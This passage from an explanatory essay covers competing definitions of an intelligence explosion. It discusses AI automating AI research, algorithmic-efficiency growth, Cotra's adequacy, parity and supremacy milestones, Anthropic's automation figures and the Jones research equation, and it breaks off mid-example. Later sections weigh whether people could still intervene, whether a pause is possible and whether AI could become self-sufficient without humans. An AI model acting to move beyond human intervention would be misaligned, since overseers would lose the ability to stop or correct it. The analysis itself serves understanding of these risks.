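# What counts as an intelligence explosion, how fast it would have to be to prevent intervention, and when AI-driven AI progress is general intelligence

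## How AI takes part in making better AI

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical surge in the abilities of artificial intelligence (AI), driven by AI itself. AI systems help build better AI systems, the better ones help more, and progress becomes far faster than it was when people did all the work. The British mathematician I. J. Good introduced the phrase in 1965 for what he thought would follow once a machine could design better machines than people can. Later writers have used it for quite different events. The differences mattered little for decades, but they matter more now because the leading AI companies use their own models for a large part of their research and engineering.

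### Building a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. Current ones include Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini models. Each is a neural network, a mathematical function with an enormous number of adjustable values called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are useful.

In pretraining, the first stage, the network receives a stretch of text and predicts what comes next, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct continuation more probable. After trillions of these steps, the network can produce grammatical prose, working code and a good deal of sound reasoning, because all of these help with prediction. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, a model card (the data sheet a developer publishes with a model), lists a broad range of training material: public web documents, code, images, audio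 and video.

A pretrained network continues text, and post-training teaches it to do what a user asks. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google used instructions paired with good responses, records of which responses people preferred, and examples of tool use. Post-training also includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour behind the high scores more likely. This works best where attempts are easy to check. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give the examples of mathematics and coding, where models now generate their own attempts and learn from whether those succeed. They add that a training run can take three months or more.

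Most of the computing happens before the final training run. Staff try out a new network design or a different mix of data on small models, keep what works, and test it again at a larger size. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest into experiments. Alongside this work, developers test each version for what it can do and for dangerous behaviour, and the results help them decide what to fix and what to try next.

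The finished model still only turns an input into an output. To make it an agent, engineers wrap it in software that gives it a goal, carries out the commands it writes, such as opening a file or running a program, feeds the results back to it, and repeats this until the task is complete. The software is ordinary code, and improving it can make the same weights considerably more useful.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides the people who develop AI into research scientists and research engineers. Research scientists think up hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas get computing power. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments from crashing, fix bugs and assemble datasets. AI took over engineering tasks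 first, above all coding.

### Labour, computing power, data, and the efficiency of methods

Progress in AI depends on research labour, data and computing power, or "compute". Training models, running experiments and running finished models (called "inference") all compete for the same chips. A shortage of any one input can limit what the others contribute. For example, a company with too few chips can't test all of its researchers' ideas.

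AI can turn one of these inputs into another. Once a model can do research tasks, a company can turn chips into research labour by running more copies of it. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement in which OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. This labour can also produce data. Toner and colleagues describe a workshop where an employee of a frontier company said he had used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand new reinforcement learning environments (practice tasks with scoring), far more than he could have written himself. Frontier companies employ thousands of researchers, but Chan and colleagues calculate that a single developer's chips could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers if AI systems reached expert level at research and cost about as much to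 run as today's.

Better methods let developers achieve more with the same inputs. The standard measure of this is algorithmic efficiency, usually written A, which is the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of capability. Suppose a company needs 100 days on all its chips to train a model that reaches a certain test score. If a researcher finds a better way to order the training data and the same score then takes 50 days, A has doubled. The company can finish in half the time, or it can train for the full 100 days with the new method and get a model that would otherwise have required twice as many chips.

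Real gains have been much larger than that. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the compute needed to match the pretraining performance of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a little over 2.5 times a year. Other estimates they collect range from 1.5 times a year for pretraining small models to 10 times a year for the whole process of making a model. The figures differ partly because they cover different things, and outsiders have only uncertain estimates of how much compute companies have used for their models since 2024. There is also evidence that methods have improved faster for large models than for small ones, in which case no single number describes the trend.

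Algorithmic efficiency measures how much computation a given level of capability requires, and does not directly measure how intelligent a model is. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, therefore says that mathematical models in which A grows explosively strictly describe an "efficiency explosion", a rapidly growing supply of AI labour at a given level of skill. He treats this result as something of a lower bound, because the same labour could also be used to make the systems more intelligent.

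### The loop

A model helps researchers find a better training method, which they use to train a better model on the same chips. The new model does more of the research than the previous one, or does it better, and helps find the next method. Chan and colleagues observe that a company can use an improved model for research almost at once, whereas improvements in chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction.

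Parts of this loop are about ten years old. Ord mentions work from 2016 in which AI found better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks, and work from 2022 in which it found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, an operation that takes up much of the computing in a neural network. AI now does more of the work, and does it better. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that the company repeats with every new model. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make that code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. AI is strongest at tasks like this one, which have a fixed goal and an automatic score. Anthropic reports that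 large gaps remained in AI's ability to choose which goals to pursue.

AI's share of the work has also grown quickly. According to Anthropic figures compiled by Chan and colleagues, AI wrote over 80 percent of the company's approved code by May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent to 26 percent between March and August 2026.

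AI can do a large share of the work on a project without greatly speeding it up. If coding takes up 40 percent of a project's time and becomes instantaneous, the project still takes 60 percent as long as before. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, but also found that some components were becoming automated while humans remained involved. These findings are consistent with each other and with Anthropic's figures.

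Other technologies have also contributed to their own improvement. Engineers design computer chips with software that runs on computer chips, and better chips make better design software possible. Sales of one generation of chips also help pay for the next. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, a chip's computing power grew a million-fold between 1971 and 2011, while investment rose 18-fold. But the semiconductor industry needed ever more research effort to keep up a steady pace, and chips never came close to designing themselves. Cunningham and colleagues remark that a definition requiring only that a technology contribute to its own improvement could fit almost any technology in human history.

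Toner and colleagues report that some observers take much the same view of AI tools, comparing them to the digital spreadsheets that replaced paper ones. Others see the same use of these tools as the beginning of what Good described. Chan and colleagues give the best reason to think AI might differ from chips. Chip design software left most of the thinking to engineers, while AI is replacing people on a growing share of research tasks, so each advance speeds up more of the process that produces the next one. This is a claim about how strong the feedback loop is, and showing that the loop exists is not enough to prove it.

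### What "recursive self-improvement" means

The usual name for the loop is recursive self-improvement, a term people use almost as loosely as "intelligence explosion". In May, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) applied it to AI that helps speed up AI research. A month later, Anthropic reserved the term for a system that could design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and said it had not reached that point. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, has since distinguished a "maximalist" version, in which AI designs its successor alone, from a "prosaic" one, in which AI compounds the productivity of the laboratories (quoted in Cunningham, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026).

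The confusion also appears in news reports. On November 27, 2026, *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026) reported that AI agents at Google's AI laboratory controlled part of its computing budget and used it to run experiments for the next Gemini model. It also reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads the work, considered full recursive self-improvement still far away. Two days later, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. Both reports can be right, because he considered only the full form far away.

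Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" very inclusively, for cases where humans do nearly all the work and cases where they do none, and whether the gains grow explosively or die out. This is the more useful convention. Under it, recursive self-improvement means that AI helps make better AI, which then contributes more, and this is already happening. The term doesn't imply that AI does all the research or that progress is speeding up, and each of those claims needs separate evidence.

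### Measuring capability

Showing that AI is improving faster requires a measure of progress. Benchmarks, fixed sets of test problems, are the oldest such measure. SWE-bench, for instance, gives a model a real codebase and bug report and checks whether its fix passes the project's tests. According to Anthropic, scores rose from low single digits to near the maximum in two years. Once scores are that high, a benchmark is no longer useful for distinguishing a good model from a better one.

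The evaluation organisation METR instead measures how long a task a model can complete. It records how long skilled people need for various software tasks and finds the length at which a model succeeds about half the time. That length was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, near the limit of what its tasks could measure. The scale is easy to understand, but it covers mostly software work, and a 12-hour programming task has no obvious equivalent in other fields such as negotiation.

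Combined indices such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, merge many benchmark results into one number, but the choice of unit is a problem. Cunningham and colleagues use the exponential of the index, and they note that the size of some of their estimates depends on that choice. A series of models that gains the same number of points every year follows a straight line on the original index but curves upward on the transformed one. The claim that capability is growing exponentially can therefore be true on one scale and false on the other, even with the same models and tests. None of these is an agreed measure of intelligence, and researchers who model the growth of A do so partly because computing costs are much easier to define.

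### One year, four verdicts

Suppose an AI company's stock of chips stays the same for a year. On January 1 it hands nearly all its coding, experiments and analysis to its own models, while a dozen people still choose the research directions. The company's algorithmic efficiency, which tripled annually in earlier years, rises 27-fold this year, equal to three ordinary years of progress (3 × 3 × 3). It grows at a steady rate of about 32 percent a month.

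Four people study the company's records and agree on every figure, but they disagree about whether an intelligence explosion has begun because they define it differently. The first follows Good and requires machines that design their successors themselves. She says no, because a dozen people are still in charge of the research. The second requires growth that keeps getting faster without outside help. He also says no, because he finds a single jump in January and a constant rate since. The third, an economist, uses the definition that Cunningham and colleagues adopt, capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, and doesn't find that in the records either. The fourth uses the definition of the researchers Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whom Cunningham quotes: "multiple years of AI progress compressed into a single year", through software alone. She says the explosion has been under way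 since the winter.

The four disagree about what should count as an explosion, so more data from the company would not settle their dispute. Even if they agreed on a definition, a government would still not know whether it could have stepped in by June. That depends on how fast progress can go before people have too little time to notice a danger and act on it. The records also don't show whether the 27-fold gain was mostly limited to tuning training code or carried over to medicine, law and engineering. Telling those cases apart requires knowing what makes an improvement general.

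## Definitions by who does the work

The oldest definition of an intelligence explosion depends on who designs the machines. Good stated it in three sentences in 1965. The woman who found no intelligence explosion in the company's records was using this definition, since her reason was that a dozen people still chose the research directions. Later writers have tried to repair Good's argument or to replace his imaginary machine with a condition that someone could check in a real company.

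### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. His argument has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses people at all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
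4. So there would be an intelligence explosion, and machines would leave human intelligence far behind.

The first step is a definition, and the second is hard to dispute. The third follows if people designed the first ultraintelligent machine. That machine is a better designer than they are, so it can design a better machine than any they could produce, including itself.

The fourth step doesn't follow, because each machine can be better than the last while the improvements shrink towards zero. Suppose the best human minds score 100 on some scale of intelligence and build a machine that scores 200. That machine designs one that scores 250, which designs one that scores 275, and each further gain is half the one before. Every machine in the series surpasses people and designs a better machine, as Good required, but none reaches 300.

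*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) reserves "recursive self-improvement" for systems that get better at improving themselves, which is a much stricter use of the term than Ord's. For example, a programmer can take a program that makes code run faster and apply it to its own code. The first pass might make it 20 percent faster and the second 3 percent, and after a few more passes there is nothing left to gain. The program doesn't meet Yampolskiy's definition because it still uses much the same methods to find improvements.

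### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

In passages from 2010 that Cunningham quotes, the philosopher David Chalmers supplies the missing premise, a "proportionality thesis" that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers uses "AI+" for AI of greater than human level and "AI++" for AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI+ and that it will lead to AI++, and he relies on the proportionality thesis for the second step.

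The thesis rules out the shrinking gains in the example. If people at 100 can design a machine at 200, that machine can design one at 400, which can design one at 800. A designer of intelligence *I* can produce a machine of intelligence *kI*, where *k* is a fixed number above 1. After *n* generations, the machines are *kⁿ* times as intelligent as the people who designed the first one. With *k* = 2, the tenth machine is about 1,000 times as intelligent. With *k* = 1.1, reaching that level takes 73 generations.

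The thesis depends on the word "always". Designing a better mind may become harder as minds improve, and the thesis fails if the difficulty grows faster than the designers' ability. Definitions by acceleration address this question of diminishing returns directly. The thesis also assumes a scale on which "twice as intelligent" means something, and researchers have no such scale. It doesn't imply a date either, because it is stated in generations of machines, and a generation could take a week or a decade.

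### Chollet's objection

Good and Chalmers both treat intelligence as something a machine has and can increase by redesigning itself. François Chollet, who created the deep learning software Keras, rejects this view in an essay. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known proponents of the intelligence explosion, quoted and answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, published the reply.

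Chollet argues that intelligence works only as part of a larger system of body, environment, other people and culture. A human brain placed in an octopus might not survive more than a few days. Children who grow up in the wild don't acquire language, and people with exceptionally high IQs don't gain exceptional power over the world. He concludes that tuning an AI's "brain" alone can't make it arbitrarily intelligent, just as speeding up the conveyor belt alone can't raise a factory's output.

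He also argues that recursive self-improvement is old and has never caused an explosion. Science produces tools and knowledge that help with further science, yet he judges that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous half-century. When one part of a system improves itself, other parts become bottlenecks, and he thinks the result is linear progress or growth that levels off.

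Yudkowsky replies that the argument from environment would also rule out humans becoming far more capable than chimpanzees, which depend on their bodies and surroundings too. He also considers the limits of human genius weak evidence about machines, because all human brains have nearly the same design and nobody has ever had a brain 100 times larger. And a machine may need experience without needing much of it. AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google DeepMind, surpassed all human knowledge of the board game Go after playing against itself for three days.

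Yudkowsky addresses bottlenecks by imagining AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times faster while their computers stay the same speed. He supposes progress might speed up only 50-fold, which would still be an enormous change. He cites world economic output as a counterexample to the claim that no complex real-world system grows exponentially. He broadly accepts that science has recently progressed linearly, but he blames human bureaucracies and wouldn't expect a single AI to have the same problem.

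Yudkowsky's reply defeats the claim that an explosion is impossible, and he says he isn't trying to make the whole case that one would occur. Go is an easy example for him because its rules are fixed and a computer can score millions of games perfectly, whereas an AI researcher has to run experiments on scarce chips. In his own thought experiment, bottlenecks eliminate 95 percent of the extra speed. Chollet's claim that progress is linear doesn't fit AI well, because algorithmic efficiency has grown exponentially since GPT-2, although the research effort behind it grew too. The rest of Chollet's objection depends on how strong the bottlenecks are, and neither man had measurements of that.

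### How big and how fast

Good didn't specify how far machine intelligence would have to rise, or how quickly. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore and Goertzel, 2011) tries to specify both. It uses 1H for human-level general intelligence and considers a rise from there to roughly 100H or 1,000H. If a 1,000H AI scientist differed from a human only in speed of thought, it could start the day with high-school physics and arrive at the theory of relativity by the end of it.

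Loosemore also argues that the explosion starts when a sufficiently qualified artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities, "turns up for work at an AGI research laboratory". A machine that could only run a household wouldn't be enough. Until AI can compete with the best human researchers, he argues, the depth and speed of human thought still set the pace, and the result is "growth as usual".

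Loosemore is much less demanding about time. Even if the climb to 1,000H took a century, he would call it "an explosion of sorts", because intelligences creating greater intelligences would be something new in the world. A thousandfold rise over a century is only 7 percent a year, a rate that some national economies have kept up for decades. He also compares a first doubling that takes five years with one that takes two months. A thousandfold rise is about ten doublings, so if each took as long as the first, AI would need about 50 years to reach 1,000H in one case and 20 months in the other.

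Loosemore considers the difference between the processes behind the two cases fairly minor, though he grants that governments and companies would have more time to adapt to the slower one. That is reasonable if the question is whether machines have taken over the work of invention, but if the question is whether people could still intervene, the difference between 50 years and 20 months matters most. He also admits that nobody has a precise measure of general intelligence that extends beyond the human range, so no test could confirm that a machine had reached 1,000H.

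### Whether research still needs people

More recent writers mostly look at whether AI research could go on without people, whereas earlier writers compared AI with the whole human mind.

Anthropic's threshold, an AI that builds its own successor with full autonomy, comes from a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. Once AI has crossed it, they expect people to still be involved, putting most of their effort into overseeing and checking a "virtual lab" that AI systems run. The pace of progress would then depend on the supply of computing power and on how quickly the systems found more efficient methods.

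In issue 460 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, Clark (2026) gives this "maximalist" version of recursive self-improvement a 60 percent chance of happening by the end of 2028. He believes the "prosaic" version, in which the laboratories' productivity gains compound, has already started at Anthropic. His main evidence is that the company added about eight times as much finished code to its shared codebase in 2026 as in earlier years. He doesn't consider this conclusive, and in June he had not yet seen AI produce a paradigm-shifting idea. A single large gain from better tools could also explain the eightfold rise. To show compounding, Anthropic would need evidence that each gain helped produce the next.

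Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, offers a way to test how much AI research depends on people. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she imagines removing all the people from a sector, then removing all the machines, and compares the damage. This gives her three milestones:

- **Adequacy** is the first point at which the sector could produce anything at all without people. Agriculture has never reached it. Tractors and combine harvesters have raised yields enormously, but with nobody to operate them they would stand idle.
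- **Parity** is the first point at which removing the AI systems would slow progress more than removing the people.
- **Supremacy** is the first point at which removing the people would increase productivity. Chess is already there, because a human partner can do no better than agree with the computer's moves.

Cotra had earlier defined "full automation" of AI research in a similar way, as the point at which the leading company could dismiss its entire technical staff and its rate of progress would fall by less than 25 percent. She calls the 25 percent figure arbitrary and places the threshold somewhat beyond parity.

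When Cotra wrote about the milestones in April 2026, she thought that AI agents left to do the research alone would probably get stuck, and that progress would stop within weeks. But she wouldn't have been very surprised to learn that AI research had already reached adequacy. She expected adequacy within a couple of years and parity perhaps two years later. She expected supremacy within another year, because parity would in effect provide millions of researchers. Adequacy could easily pass unnoticed, since no company would hand over its research to AI that could barely keep it going.

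### When AI does 95 percent of the tasks

In a hypothetical company, AI does 95 of every 100 research and engineering tasks. People do the other five, choosing which problems to work on and deciding which results to trust.

Whether this company has Good's ultraintelligent machine depends on why people still do those five tasks. If people do them better than the AI, it doesn't, because Good's machine has to surpass people at everything. But the machine may already exist if the AI would choose just as well and people are involved only because company rules require a human signature. Anthropic's definition separates the same two cases, because it concerns what a system can do, not what its owners allow. Under Loosemore's definition, the explosion hasn't begun as long as the research has to wait for people to think. Clark's prosaic version may well apply if the productivity gains compound.

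Cotra's test can distinguish these situations. Suppose the company makes 100 units of progress a year, and removing its AI systems would cut that to 10, a 90 percent drop. The table gives five possible results of removing the people instead.

| Progress without people | Loss | Milestone reached |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | None |
| 5 | 95% | Adequacy |
| 40 | 60% | Parity |
| 80 | 20% | Full automation, by Cotra's 25 percent threshold |
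| 110 | None (a gain of 10%) | Supremacy |

AI does 95 percent of the tasks in every row, but if the agents would end up doing useless work without a person to choose the next problem, the company hasn't even reached adequacy.

The tasks left to humans also limit the company's speed, an effect known in computing as Amdahl's law. If those tasks used to take up 5 percent of a project's time, the project can run at most 20 times as fast, even if AI does the rest instantly. Five percent of the tasks can easily take more than 5 percent of the time, because choosing a research problem usually takes longer than fixing a bug. If they took 30 percent, the limit would be a little over three times as fast. Favaro and Clark report that this is already happening on a small scale at Anthropic, where AI produces so much code that human review has become a bottleneck.

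They nevertheless argue that progress would keep compounding even if Claude never learned to choose research directions well, because each researcher could direct far more work than before. That is plausible for a while, but the gains eventually run into the same limit if people don't make decisions any faster or better.

People disagree about how much the last 5 percent matters. Favaro and Clark discuss the objection that choosing problems is the most important part of research, and that AI can't drive progress on its own without this judgment. They answer that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the network design behind current frontier models, are years apart. Most progress, they argue, comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude is already good at.

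### What Anthropic's figures measure

Anthropic's figures show roughly how far a real company is from the 95 percent case. Claude writes over 80 percent of the company's merged code, and in August it "led" 26 percent of research and development. The Associated Press report *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026) explains that leading means Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervise. About 90 percent of the work was "collaboration", in which Claude does large chunks under close human direction. The two shares must overlap, because they add up to more than 100 percent. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at the company in August.

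The share of work that AI does is easy to mistake for a gain in speed. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. In March, Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, and Anthropic expects the real figure to be somewhat lower.

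AI's share can also rise without AI taking over anything people used to do. If an engineer merges eight times as much code as before and AI writes 80 percent of it, the remaining 20 percent is still 1.6 times the engineer's old output. Anthropic's engineers probably do write less code by hand than before, since the company says they mostly direct and review, and some of the remaining lines come from other automatic tools. But some of Claude's output is clearly additional. In April 2026, it made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that the job would have taken a person four years, and Anthropic says this kind of work wouldn't otherwise have happened.

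Most importantly, the shares don't show what would happen if the people left. Anthropic has better evidence on that question, from a test of its models' judgment. Its researchers looked at 129 moments in real work sessions where a person had taken an unhelpful detour. They showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the person's choice. The judge preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51 percent of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview's 64 percent of the time in April 2026. But in 127 other cases, where the person had made a strong choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

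Anthropic also gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was how much they closed the gap between what the weak supervisor achieved alone and what the strong model achieved when it trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent over 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models. This is an example of the 95 percent case, and it doesn't show whether the agents could have found a problem worth solving.

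### What AI researchers expect

Researchers disagree about whether AI will be able to do that last part. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 of them from August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry, and two worked at nonprofits. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered how AI might automate AI research, how companies would use such systems, and the risks.

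The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion to participants as a process in which AI develops more advanced AI, which develops still more advanced AI, faster and better each time, and capabilities grow exponentially. Past a certain point, the process sustains itself and "no longer requires human intervention". The interview script in the paper's appendix differs slightly, replacing exponential growth with "explosive growth" that goes "beyond our comprehension". Both versions combine a claim about who does the work with claims about speed, so a researcher who expected full automation but steady progress would have had no simple way to answer.

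Only two of the 25 participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. But participants raised technical doubts about explosive growth in 16 interviews. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought AI could easily produce ideas and the difficulty would be telling good ones from bad. One company researcher said the key threshold was a model being able to evaluate its own answers, because human time would then no longer be a constraint.

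Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvements to existing methods. Academics were more divided. Several expected major obstacles, though one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student. Company researchers said their leaders encouraged them to discuss these scenarios, while an academic said that raising them could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

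Field and colleagues report competing explanations for the split. People inside the companies have watched AI improve firsthand and have seen earlier objections fail. But people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join those companies, which also have commercial reasons to exaggerate. The interviews don't show which group is right.

The interviews also cannot establish how common either view is. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and about one in seven agreed to take part. They found some participants by searching for papers on topics like "intelligence explosion" and "recursive self-improvement", others at related workshops, and ten through professional contacts and recommendations. This made people who had already thought seriously about the subject much more likely to be included, although the researchers also sought out people who disagreed. One author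 developed the categories for the analysis, and Claude sorted participants' positions for the charts, so nobody tested whether a second person would classify the answers the same way. The interviews also took place before most of the growth in automation that Anthropic has since reported. Field and colleagues make no claim about a consensus among AI researchers, and the study is most useful as a record of people's reasons.

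### Doing without people and being beyond their control

The phrase "no longer requires human intervention" means that a process can run without people, though people may still be able to stop it. Lifts, for example, no longer need operators but still have a stop button.

Even a fully automated AI laboratory would depend heavily on people. Cotra sets separate milestones for AI research and AI production, which includes chip factories, the machines inside them and power plants. AI could reach supremacy in research while people still supplied all the hardware and electricity and could cut them off. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) describes a much more demanding milestone, a population of AI systems that could survive and grow indefinitely without humans. Cotra considers this plausible within five to ten years. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she debates the forecast with the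 journalist Timothy B. Lee, who believes AI might never reach that milestone.

Human involvement doesn't guarantee control either, because people could be making the decisions in every laboratory without anyone being able to halt the race between them. Favaro and Clark say that a single company could pause immediately, but that this would mostly change who was in the lead. Stopping all frontier development would require several companies in different countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had done so, and training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos.

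Full automation would still remove a useful safeguard. While people choose the research directions, the work regularly has to wait for a decision that someone can refuse to make. Without people in that role, someone has to notice a problem and step in, and the time they have depends on how fast the systems improve. A laboratory with no human researchers whose systems improved by 7 percent a year would meet Anthropic's definition, but its owners would have years to switch it off.

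## Definitions by acceleration

Fully automating AI research doesn't guarantee that progress will accelerate, and progress can also accelerate while people do the research. Some economists therefore define an intelligence explosion by whether growth keeps speeding up, regardless of who does the research. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) defines a software intelligence explosion as a self-sustaining acceleration in AI progress while computing power and human labour stay the same.

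Acceleration here means that the growth rate, the percentage by which capability or efficiency grows in a given time, is rising. A company whose algorithmic efficiency doubles every year gains more each year than the year before, but its growth rate is constant. If its doublings take 12 months, then 9, then 7, its growth rate is rising.

Acceleration is "self-sustaining" if AI systems could keep raising the growth rate with the same people and the same chips. According to estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues, the staff of frontier companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If progress sped up only because of this hiring and buying, it would slow down again when the money ran out, so it would not count as self-sustaining.

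### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, posed the question before anyone had numbers for it. An AI can use its thinking to obtain more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, all of which let it do more thinking. He called the gains "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and argued that the dispute over Good's prediction was really about how large those returns are.

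He illustrated this with the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi ran in Chicago in December 1942. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, which can split more atoms. The multiplication factor *k* is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. In Fermi's reactor, *k* reached 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. Fermi shut the reactor down after 28 minutes. He had that much time only because a small share of the neutrons emerged late. Without the delay, the same *k* would have doubled the count every tenth of a second.

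Yudkowsky sketched three possibilities for AI:

- In an **intelligence fizzle**, returns shrink so fast that reinvestment is nearly worthless. Suppose an AI that puts in *w* units of thought gains log(*w*) units. With 1,000 units it gains 6.908. If it adds those to its next attempt, it gains 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing.
- In an **intelligence combustion**, AI behaves like the world economy, which has reinvested its gains for decades and grown roughly exponentially. Growth gets faster as AI takes over more of the work, but gradually enough for people to have some chance to react.
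- In an **intelligence explosion**, an AI improves its own hardware and algorithms, which humans could never do with their brains, and its growth curve rises far more steeply than theirs.

Yudkowsky starts his argument for an intelligence explosion with human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so large gains in intelligence don't seem to require exponentially more effort. Yudkowsky calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified", and evolution is a very different process from engineering.

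The nuclear pile analogy can also mislead, because with a constant *k* above 1, neutrons multiply exponentially, so their growth rate stays constant rather than accelerating. Yudkowsky wanted people to write down explicit curves for the returns they expected, and economists studying AI have since done so with an equation they already used for research in general.

### The research equation

The economist Charles Jones published the basic model in 1995. Applied to AI, it is:

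dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

- **A** is algorithmic efficiency, and **dA/dt** is how fast it is increasing.
- **L** is the amount of research labour.
- **δ** (delta) is a constant for how productive research is overall.
- **λ** (lambda) measures how much extra researchers add. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. A value below 1 means they partly duplicate each other's work.
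- **β** (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, the same staff can keep up the same percentage growth forever. The higher it is, the more each advance slows the next.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δ · L^λ · A^(−β). If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, doubling the number of researchers raises the growth rate by 52 percent, and each doubling of A lowers it by 24 percent. A laboratory with a constant staff therefore keeps making progress, but at a declining growth rate.

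One reason for the slowdown is that people can make each discovery only once. Tadepalli gives two examples, removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of its training data. Both were easy gains that developers have already made.

The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, *r*. With these numbers it is 1.5, so if a laboratory doubles its research staff, efficiency (A) can rise by one and a half doublings, or 2.8-fold, before the growing difficulty brings the growth rate back to where it was.

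### When AI supplies the labour

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computing power, C. If A doubles, the company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so L = C · A. The growth rate becomes:

δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

A doubling of A now speeds research up by a factor of 2^λ through the extra labour and slows it down by a factor of 2^β because ideas are harder to find. If λ is larger than β, each doubling arrives sooner than the last. Progress therefore accelerates when *r* is above 1, continues at a constant rate when *r* is exactly 1, and slows when *r* is below 1. Extra chips raise the growth rate at any given A but don't affect whether that rate then rises or falls.

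The same substitution turns the research equation into dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β), and some papers use "*r*" for the exponent 1+λ−β instead of the ratio λ/β. Both cross 1 where λ equals β, but otherwise they generally differ. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the ratio is 1.5 and the exponent is 1.2. With λ = 0.06 and β = 0.04, the ratio is still 1.5, but the exponent is only 1.02 and the acceleration is far weaker.

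Three hypothetical companies illustrate the threshold. Each company's efficiency is growing tenfold a year, or doubling every 110 days, when AI takes over the research. The first company has *r* = 1.5, with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4. The second has *r* = 0.67, with λ = 0.4 and β = 0.6. The third has *r* = 1, with λ and β equal.

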